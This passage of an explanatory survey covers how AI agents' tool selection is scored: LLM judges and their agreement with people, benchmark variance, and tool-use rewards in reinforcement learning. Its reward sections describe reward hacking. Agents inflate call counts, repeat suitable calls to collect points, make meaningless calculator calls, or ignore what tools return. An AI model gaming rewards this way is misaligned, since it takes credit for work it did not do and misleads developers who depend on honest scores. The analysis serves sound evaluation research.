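A program can check whether a file exists or an order was cancelled, but it can't tell from a trace whether a better tool was available. In the receipts run, someone has to compare the descriptions of the four tools with the task and decide that `convert_currency` would have done the second step better than `search`. A reference list still depends on this judgement, which its author made in advance. People can judge a few hundred traces this way. For larger numbers, evaluators usually use an LLM judge, and then have to check whether its judgements match people's and stay the same across repeated runs.

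### How an LLM judge rates tool selection

The Agent GPA framework (the letters stand for goal, plan and action) has a separate judge for each of six aspects of a run, including tool selection. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* gives the full prompt, which asks for a score from 0 to 3 for the whole trace:

| Score | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 3 | Consistently picked the most suitable tool, used any tool its instructions required, and used none where its own reasoning was enough |
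| 1 or 2 | Mostly chose well, but sometimes missed a better tool, called one needlessly or gave a weak reason |
| 0 | Often picked unsuitable tools, passed over obviously better ones, or did without a tool it needed |

Before scoring, the judge must copy out every tool's description and list each poor choice with the step where it happened. The judge's instructions are to ignore wrong arguments, wasted retries and departures from the agent's plan, which other judges cover. In one of the prompt's examples, which resembles the receipts run, an agent searched the web through a Python interpreter although a dedicated search tool was available.

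The receipts run would probably get a middle score, but the prompt doesn't define the difference between a 1 and a 2. A run with one poor choice in three calls could also get the same score as a run with one in thirty.

Splunk, a company that sells monitoring software, has a yes-or-no check called Tool Selection Quality. If the agent should have used a tool, the answer is yes only if it picked the correct one and gave all the required arguments correct values. The answer is no if the agent called a tool when the user had no open request, when no tool could help, or when the conversation already contained the necessary information.

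That list doesn't include what the model knows from training. If a user asks for the capital of France and a search tool is available, Splunk's rule, read literally, calls for a search, while Agent GPA's rubric favours answering directly.

Splunk's software asks a language model for several separate verdicts and shows the user an explanation from the majority. Voting reduces random errors. If each verdict has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a misreading that the model repeats every time.

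### Agreement with people

Many evaluations of tool calling use an LLM judge but report little about how well it judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of such judges, notes that earlier work gave a judge's reliability as one overall figure from a small sample, without varying task difficulty. Agent GPA and FinTrace do report separate figures for each criterion.

Agent GPA used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge 117 traces of one research agent. The researchers split the traces into a development set, from which they took examples for the judge's prompt, and a test set. Kappa between judge and human on tool selection was 0.859 on the development set and 0.858 on the test set, so the judge agreed with human ratings about as closely on traces that weren't used to write its prompt.

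However, it is unclear what this kappa of 0.86 measures. On the development set, the judge and the human gave the same tool-selection score to only 72% of the traces, even after the researchers merged the two middle scores. Ordinary kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so the 0.86 must come from different labels or from a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. The paper doesn't state which. On the test set, raw agreement was 87%.

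Agreement among the paper's human annotators was 0.70 on the development set and 0.67 on the test set. These figures cover all six criteria together, so they don't show how well people agree on tool selection alone. A separate figure for tool selection would indicate how much agreement to expect from a judge.

Experts marked 281 errors in the test traces, and the researchers classified 104 of them as tool-selection errors. The judge caught 101 of these. But the published rates imply that it also flagged 55 errors that people had assigned only to other categories, so about a third of its tool-selection flags were wrong by the human standard. It cited the correct step for only 67 of the 104. This judge could warn a developer that a run contains poor choices, but an index that awards points at each opportunity requires identifying which call was poor.

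*FinTrace* tested its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three criteria, with 30 traces for each. Two people scored every trace from 1 to 5. The paper reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and can treat a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It reports the judge's agreement with their average score as weighted kappa, which also counts smaller disagreements less.

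| Criterion | Between two people (alpha) | Between judge and people (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the tool calls | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Logical order of the calls | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Quality of the final answer | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The judge agrees with people least on the relevance of the calls, which is the closest of the three to tool selection. The order of the calls seems much easier to agree on, although agreement of 0.98 is surprisingly high. The two annotators' average scores differed by 0.2 points for each of the three models tested, which leaves almost no room for other disagreement.

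On answer quality, the judge agreed more closely with the average of two people's scores than the two people agreed with each other. This can happen because averaging cancels some of their individual leanings, and it doesn't mean the judge is more accurate than a person.

FinTrace also reports that the annotators ranked the three models in the expected order, but each pair of annotators scored only one model, so a stricter pair would have made its model look worse. The two people who scored GPT-5.4's answers differed by 0.8 points on average over the same ten traces, while GPT-5.4's lead over the next model was 0.3. The ranking on answer quality could therefore reflect who did the scoring.

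Changing the judge can change the scores substantially. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescored FinTrace's runs, Llama-3.3-70B's score for relevant calls rose from 2.41 to 3.71 out of 5. The overall ranking of the 13 models hardly changed, but three of the nine measures behind it are computed by a program and don't depend on the judge. On relevance alone, DeepSeek's own model moved from ninth place to fifth. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even if the judges used the same prompt.

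### Why raw agreement misleads

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tested agents that have to act on pictures, for example by entering the details from a photographed poster in a calendar. A language model plays the user and sends the pictures. If it forgets one, the agent may fail through no fault of its own, so a second LLM judge checks the simulated user's behaviour. One person labelled 100 of the conversations for comparison:

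| | Judge: user behaved well | Judge: user failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: user behaved well | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Human: user failed | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The judge and the human agreed on 77 of 100 conversations, fewer than the 90 they would have agreed on if the judge had approved every one. The judge approved 79% and the human 90%, so they would agree on 0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.10 = 73.2% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.77 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732), or 0.14. The 21 conversations the judge rejected included four of the ten failures, and 21 picked at random would include about two.

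The judge that scored the agent's own work agreed with people on 86% of the runs, only nine points more, but its kappa was 0.71. People passed 44% of those runs, so agreement by chance was much less likely. Three experts who labelled the same runs independently had a kappa of 0.78 among themselves, so the judge agreed with people almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

The same problem arises with tool selection whenever most choices are good. If people rate 95% of an agent's calls as fine, a judge that never finds a fault agrees with them 95% of the time.

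Kappa depends on how common each label is. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of good calls and 90% of bad calls has a kappa of 0.80 if half the calls are bad, but only 0.59 if 10% are. A fixed minimum, such as the 0.75 the Tool Dexterity Index requires among its experts, is therefore harder to meet on tasks where mistakes are rare.

Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Ma and colleagues tried four judges on the same 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a kappa of 0.71 and Qwen3.5-397B had one of 0.74, but Sonnet passed 34% of the runs and Qwen passed 51%. An agent's score could therefore differ by 17 points between two judges with similar kappas. Publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements would reveal this difference in strictness. Qwen also seemed to favour agents built on Qwen models. Compared with a Gemini judge, it scored those agents 6.8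 points higher and the others only 1.3 points higher.

### The same benchmark run 23 times

All these comparisons use fixed traces. In practice, the agent also behaves differently on each run, so the score varies with both the scoring and the agent's behavior. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same settings and the same 95 tasks. The agent passed between 55 and 73 tasks per run (57.9% to 76.8%), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

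The agent may have chosen different tools from one run to the next. The evaluator also varied, because its criteria changed and it used an LLM judge. Every repetition produced new traces as well as new verdicts, so the design can't separate these two sources of variation, as Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. They would have had to score the same traces repeatedly to isolate the judge's share of the variation.

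Ma and colleagues ran all 258 tasks three times and found a standard deviation of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. When they reran only the judge on fixed traces, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.8. For Kimi, the judge alone seems to vary more than the judge and agent together, which can't be the true pattern, but three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. The results still suggest that a judge with fixed criteria can be much steadier than LiveMCPBench's whole procedure.

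It helps to know how much variation to expect from luck. If each of 95 tasks were an independent draw with a 69% chance of success, the standard deviation of the score would be

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

The observed 5.4 is not clearly higher, since 23 runs leave the true value anywhere between about 4.2 and 7.6.

Treating every task as equally uncertain usually overstates how much an agent's score will vary between runs, because agents tend to pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 desktop-computer tasks five times. It fully completed 42 of them in every run, six in none, and two in only some. The standard deviation of its score, which includes partial credit, was 1.8 points, compared with the 4.7 points expected from independent draws at its success rate of 87%.

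LiveMCPBench is therefore unusually unstable. Either the outcome of nearly every task was uncertain, or many tasks succeeded or failed together, perhaps because a web service they relied on was down during one run.

The difference of 18.9 points between the best and worst runs is the figure that Vaghasiya and colleagues stress, but it depends on how often they ran the benchmark. Each new run can set a new record high or low, and no run can bring the extremes closer together. The standard deviation describes the typical distance from the mean, so more runs make it more accurate without pushing it up. With a true standard deviation of 5.4 points and normally distributed scores, the expected range is:

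| Number of runs | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 13 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 23 | 21 points |
| 100 | 27 points |

Even independent draws at 69% would produce a range of about 18 points over 23 runs. Two benchmarks can therefore be compared by their standard deviations, but by their ranges only if both had the same number of runs.

### How large a gap between two agents has to be

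When two agents each run once, both scores contain run-to-run error. If both have a standard deviation of 5.4 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points. A common rule is to take a gap seriously if it is at least twice its standard error. Averaging n runs per agent divides the standard error by √n:

| Runs per agent | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed |
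|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 points | 15.3 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 23 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |

With one run each, one agent would have to pass about 15 more of the 95 tasks than the other before the gap could be distinguished from luck. With five runs each, it would have to pass about six and a half more on average. Smaller gaps can still be real.

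These thresholds apply to a gap that an evaluator has already observed. If one agent is truly 15.3 points better, the observed gap will fall below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of exceeding the threshold, the true difference has to be about 22 points with one run per agent and about 10 with five.

Leaderboards make the problem worse because they compare many agents at once. If ten equally good agents each ran LiveMCPBench once, the best would typically finish about 17 points ahead of the worst (the expected range for ten runs in the earlier table).

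Scores on larger benchmarks vary less between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers used. Setting the model to temperature 0 didn't remove the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on the same benchmark takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed because error shrinks only with the square root of that number.

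Whether a single run is enough to rank agents reliably also depends on how much their true scores differ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures the reliability of one run as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between agents. If the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the same as the run-to-run error, the reliability of one run is 0.50, and averaging five runs raises it to 0.83. If the true scores are half as spread out, the reliability is 0.20 for one run and 0.56 for five. The same benchmark can therefore rank agents well when their true scores vary widely but poorly when they are close together.

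*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, had eight agents attempt every task three times. The same two agents came first and second in all three rounds and the same agent came last, but the agents in fifth, sixth and seventh place changed order from round to round. Those three were within three points of each other on average, while the winner led the last agent by 24 points.

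Running the same tasks repeatedly gives a better estimate of how an agent does on those tasks, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Five runs of 95 tasks contain no more kinds of task than one run does, so an evaluator who wants to know how the agent would do on other work also needs more tasks.

### Consistent labels and correct labels

Agent GPA's tool-selection judge is very consistent, with an alpha of 0.91 across five runs on 58 of the test traces. But runs of the same judge aren't independent, and if it mistakes a bad argument for a bad choice of tool once, it will probably do so again. So the high alpha is compatible with the 55 flags that people had assigned to other categories.

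The researchers also had a program rewrite some of the other judges' prompts to reduce the variation between repetitions. For plan quality, this raised alpha from 0.63 to 0.81. A judge can eliminate variation by giving every trace a 2. Alpha falls when a judge stops distinguishing between traces in this way, but it can still be high when a judge distinguishes between them on the wrong grounds.

Averaging has the same limit. The mean of the 23 LiveMCPBench runs has a standard error of only about 1.1 points, but averaging can't correct the kind of wrong verdicts that the expert audit found. If the evaluator wrongly fails ten more tasks per run than it wrongly passes, the average will be about ten points too low, however many runs it includes. Adding human raters doesn't necessarily help either, since Gurram's three labellers sometimes agreed on the wrong label.

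In the receipts run, one judge could always score the search as misuse, while another could always score it as ignoring a better tool. Both would be consistent, and repeating the scoring could not show which is right. Rerunning the second step with each tool could at least test whether the converter was the better choice.

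## Tool-use scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Training an agent on a tool-use score is a severe test of the score, because training reinforces whatever earns points, whether or not it takes skill. An agent not trained on the score is unlikely to split one sum into seven calculator calls, although doing so can raise its Tool Dexterity Index (TDI) when the evaluator counts opportunities from the trace. If a few training attempts did this, training would make it more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. A score vulnerable to it can still be useful for comparing agents whose developers never trained them on that score.

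### Rewarding only the answer

The simplest reward is an outcome score. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that this reward teaches models to overuse tools.

The researchers tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. Problems it solved in at least half of the attempts counted as simple for that model, and the rest as complex. The researchers then gave each model access to a Python interpreter, which runs short programs, and counted how often the model called it over eight more attempts.

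| Group | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Simple problems: correct without tool | Simple problems: correct with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Six open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8% | 81.3% |

The reported average of 0.93 calls per simple problem is the mean of the three group averages. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.09 to 3.09. All three groups called the tool almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones, so how often they called it depended little on need.

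Some of the calls on simple problems were probably useful, since a model could fail such a problem half the time. The drop in accuracy is also partly a selection effect, because the researchers picked the simple problems by their results without the tool. A few qualified by luck and would have scored lower on any second test. Claude Haiku 4.5's results also look wrong. It was counted as failing 959 of the grade-school problems, possibly because the program misread its answers.

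The models trained by reinforcement learning made 65% more calls on simple problems than the open models, but the gap comes from one model, ReTool-32B. The other three average 0.87 calls, about the same as the open models.

Following one model through training gives better evidence. When Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with an outcome-only reward, its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on AIME, a difficult maths contest for American high-school students.

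They then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct attempt, up to 16 calls. Before this deduction, a correct answer still earned 1 point, and a wrong one still earned −1. A correct answer therefore earned at least 0.2, always more than a wrong one, however many calls it used. The table shows accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets. The models in the "price per call" rows had already gone through outcome-only training.

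| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7B, outcome only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, price per call | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, before training | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| 32B, outcome only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, price per call | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

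The paper reports that penalizing tool calls reduced the average number of calls from 5.1 to 1.7 for the smaller model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for the larger one. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.9 for the larger one, although averaging the larger model's separate results gives 2.6 calls before the change and a gain of 0.6 points. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. An appendix on other training settings lists averages of 4.7 to 5.1 calls for the smaller model, and the paper doesn't explain why these are so much higher than 1.7.

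Outcome-only training evidently led to many unnecessary calls, but it also halved the larger model's calls on the easy GSM8K problems. Calls increased mainly on the contest problems, where accuracy more than doubled.

Other studies also differ on whether tool calls rise or fall during training. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) found that redundant calls grew steadily during ordinary training. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per sample. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), calls fell during training from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12.

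### Three rewards in a toy task

Srinivasan compared three rewards in *Learning When to Use Tools*, a student project for a Stanford course. In its toy setting, an agent chooses between thinking, calculating, looking up a fact and answering. The agent is a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. Without tools, its chance of a correct answer is 90% on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. The right tools raise this to about 100%, and a third of the tasks need both tools.

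All three rewards give 1 point for a correct answer and deduct 0.01 per step. The second also deducts 0.05 per tool call. The third instead adds 0.1 for each call to a tool that suits the task and deducts 0.05 for each call to one that doesn't. The adjusted score in the table is accuracy minus 0.1 per call.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calls per task | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 99.7% | 1.32 | 0.87 |
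| Price per call | 98.5% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Points for suitable calls | 98.0% | 8.09 | 0.17 |

The outcome-only agent used tools on almost every task. Its overuse was mild, because using the right tools every time takes about 1.3 calls per task. The agent penalized for its calls made fewer than half as many calls as the outcome-only agent on easy tasks and just as many on the others.

The third agent repeated a suitable call until it had nearly reached the limit of ten steps. Each repeat earned 0.1 points minus a penalty of 0.01, so eight suitable calls and a correct answer scored 8 × 0.09 + 0.99 = 1.71 points, compared with 1.08 for one call and a correct answer. The project reported a rate of unnecessary calls of zero for this agent, evidently because it didn't count repeated calls to the right tool as unnecessary. An index that gave +1 for every suitable call and divided by the number of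 calls would give the agent a perfect score. Fixing the opportunities in advance and giving points only once for each would remove the benefit of repeating calls.

Srinivasan chose the success rates, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about real agents. But the exploit follows from the arithmetic, and any agent trained on such a reward could use it.

### How a flat price suppresses needed calls

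Srinivasan also varied the penalty per call. At a penalty of 0.50, a call subtracts 0.51 points from the reward, including the step penalty. On a medium task that needs one tool, the call raises the chance of success from 50% to about 100%, which adds 0.50 points to the expected reward, so the agent does slightly better by guessing. In the experiment, raising the penalty from zero to 0.50 cut calls on medium tasks from an average of 1.30 to zero, and accuracy fell from 100% to 53%.

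On a hard task that needs one tool, calling it still raises the net score, because the call gains 0.90 points and the penalty is 0.51. If the task needs two tools, the penalties total 1.02, which is more than the calls gain. The agent averaged 0.68 calls per hard task, about what it would average if it used tools only on the two thirds of hard tasks that need exactly one.

A fixed penalty per call therefore reduces the reward most on tasks with many steps. Suppose a correct total in the receipts example earns 1 point and each call deducts 0.20. Making all three calls earns 0.40. Reading the file and doing the rest from memory loses only 0.20, so it earns more on average whenever the agent's chance of being right is above 60%. Training on this reward could teach an agent to skip two calls even if it then gets almost 40% of totals wrong.

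Zeng and colleagues used a much lower penalty for tool calls, relative to the two-point difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. A first call always increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points, which may be why accuracy changed so little.

### Two current reward formulas

Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve maths problems with a calculator. Their reward, in *ARCHER*, is:

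reward = 2 × answer + 1 × tool use + 0.5 × process + 0.25 × resemblance to the reference − length penalty

The answer part is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The process part covers matters such as correct formatting and whether the agent included a checking step. The tool-use part depends on whether the reference solution uses the calculator:

- If it does, the agent earns 0.2 for making at least one call, up to 0.2 for having a recorded result for each call, and up to 0.6 for results that match the calculator's output.
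- If it doesn't, the agent earns 1 for leaving the calculator alone and 0.8 for using it, however many calls it makes.

A needless call therefore lowers this part of the reward by 0.2, while leaving out a needed one lowers it by 1. On this part alone, an agent should call the calculator when the chance that the reference uses it is above one in six. That threshold is much lower than the TDI's 40% when needless calls count as misuse. The penalty for needless calls also seldom applies, because only 326 of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems have no marked calculations. An agent that always used the calculator would lose little reward.

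The formula checks whether the calculator's result is right, but not whether the calculation has anything to do with the problem. A model that solved the problem without the calculator and then used it to compute 1 + 1 would earn full marks for both the answer and tool use.

Even so, the tool-use part of the reward seems to have helped. A Falcon model reached 86.0% on GSM8K with the full reward, 81.7% without the tool-use part and 82.4% when the reward scored only the answer. Dixit and colleagues give one result for each reward, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary if they repeated the training.

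*EnvFactory*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), trains agents on multi-step tasks in simulated software:

reward = α × call matching + (1 − α) × final state − γ × length penalty

Xu and colleagues' reward combines call matching with a final-state comparison because neither the calls nor the final state is enough to identify a correct run. The call-matching score, which ranges from 0 to 1, compares the agent's calls with a reference list. The final-state part compares the databases after the run. The reward also includes a length penalty to discourage long sequences of calls. The weights α and γ set how much each part counts.

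The receipts task changes no data, so the run would get full credit for leaving the data unchanged. With equal weights and a call-matching score of 2/3, its reward would be 0.83 before the length penalty. An agent that did nothing would still get 0.50, because it would receive the same credit for unchanged data.

When Xu and colleagues tried five values of α, equal weights gave the best result on BFCL, at 41.4%, and either part alone did worse. BFCL also scores calls and final states, so this partly tests whether training on one score raises a similar one. All three models improved on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but only the smallest improved on τ²-Bench, from 14.7% to 18.3%. The other two fell from 25.3% to 24.8% and from 32.3% to 29.1%, though they did improve when they learned from example runs before reinforcement learning.

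*MATCH* (2026) points out that a call-matching reward that adds up points for names and arguments can give points for correct arguments attached to the wrong tool. Its own reward requires the tool name to match first.

### Exploits in larger models

Language and vision models learn similar shortcuts. When *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* rewarded every tool call, whether or not it was useful, the model made many redundant ones. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a narrower bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. With this bonus, one model called the tool more often, including on questions it could already answer, where a call could only hurt accuracy. A newer model that was already familiar with the tool changed much less.

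A reward for calls that suit the goal can still fail if it ignores what the calls return. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a model trained on such a reward had a rising tool-call reward late in training while its reward for correct answers collapsed. The answer reward stayed stable when the tool-call reward also depended on the information returned.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking", which is harder to detect. The agent makes well-formed calls and gives correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. Neither an outcome score nor a check of the calls' format would reveal this.

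### Whether fewer calls cost accuracy

Penalizing tool calls in the reward can remove many of them without lowering accuracy, but the result depends on how many of the calls were unnecessary. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang et al., 2025) reported up to 68.3% fewer calls at comparable accuracy with a method called OTC. *AdaTIR* (2026) disputes this, citing a 14.2% drop in accuracy for OTC in one comparison. Its own method, which adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem, cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.6 points. However, the OTC figures come from a setting that allowed three calls per problem, while *AdaTIR* allowed one.

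Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, rebuilt OTC and compared it with their own reward on GAIA, a benchmark of long research tasks:

| Model size | Before training: success (calls) | OTC: success (calls) | CARE-PO, low effort: success (calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) |
| 9B | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) |
| 27B | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) |

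Both methods cut calls by 39% or more without a clear loss of accuracy. The 27B result for OTC comes from an early stage of training, because the model later almost stopped using tools, making 0.01 calls per attempt. Ye and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A reward may credit the agent for saving calls even when it gathers no evidence, and once every attempt at a task makes the same number of calls, the penalty for calls no longer distinguishes between attempts. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that heavy penalties can make training unstable.

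Another problem is that OTC's target shrinks as the model makes fewer calls, because OTC compares each attempt with the shortest correct attempt at the same task. CARE-PO instead fixes a budget for each task before training, based on how many calls a trimmed successful run needed. One extra call uses a third of a three-call budget but a tenth of a ten-call budget, which avoids the bias against long tasks that a flat per-call penalty creates. CARE-PO also doubles the penalty for repeated calls and penalizes missing evidence, so an agent can't lower its total penalty just by stopping early.

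There were many wasted tool calls to remove on GAIA. For the 9B model, more than half of the reduction in calls came from runs that had used all 20 permitted calls, and nearly all of those runs had failed. But a language model that labelled the calls judged 21% of the removed calls necessary.

Cutting calls did more harm on shorter questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly need two facts, OTC reduced the 4B model's calls from 2.9 to 0.8, and the model's success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. CARE-PO kept the success rate at 44.8% with about 1.3 calls. But on 2Wiki, a similar test, CARE-PO's low-effort setting lowered the 9B model's success rate from 75.8% to 63.2%, so a budget for each task doesn't always preserve the calls it needs.

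*ToolVision* (2026) instead bases its reward on experiments that test the model with and without the tool. It gives extra points for successful tool use only on questions where this comparison shows that the tool helps. On other questions, the reward does not favour calling the tool. On all questions, the agent loses points only for calls beyond a set number. This makes the reward reflect more closely whether the model needs the tool, but developers have to run the comparison for each model before training it.
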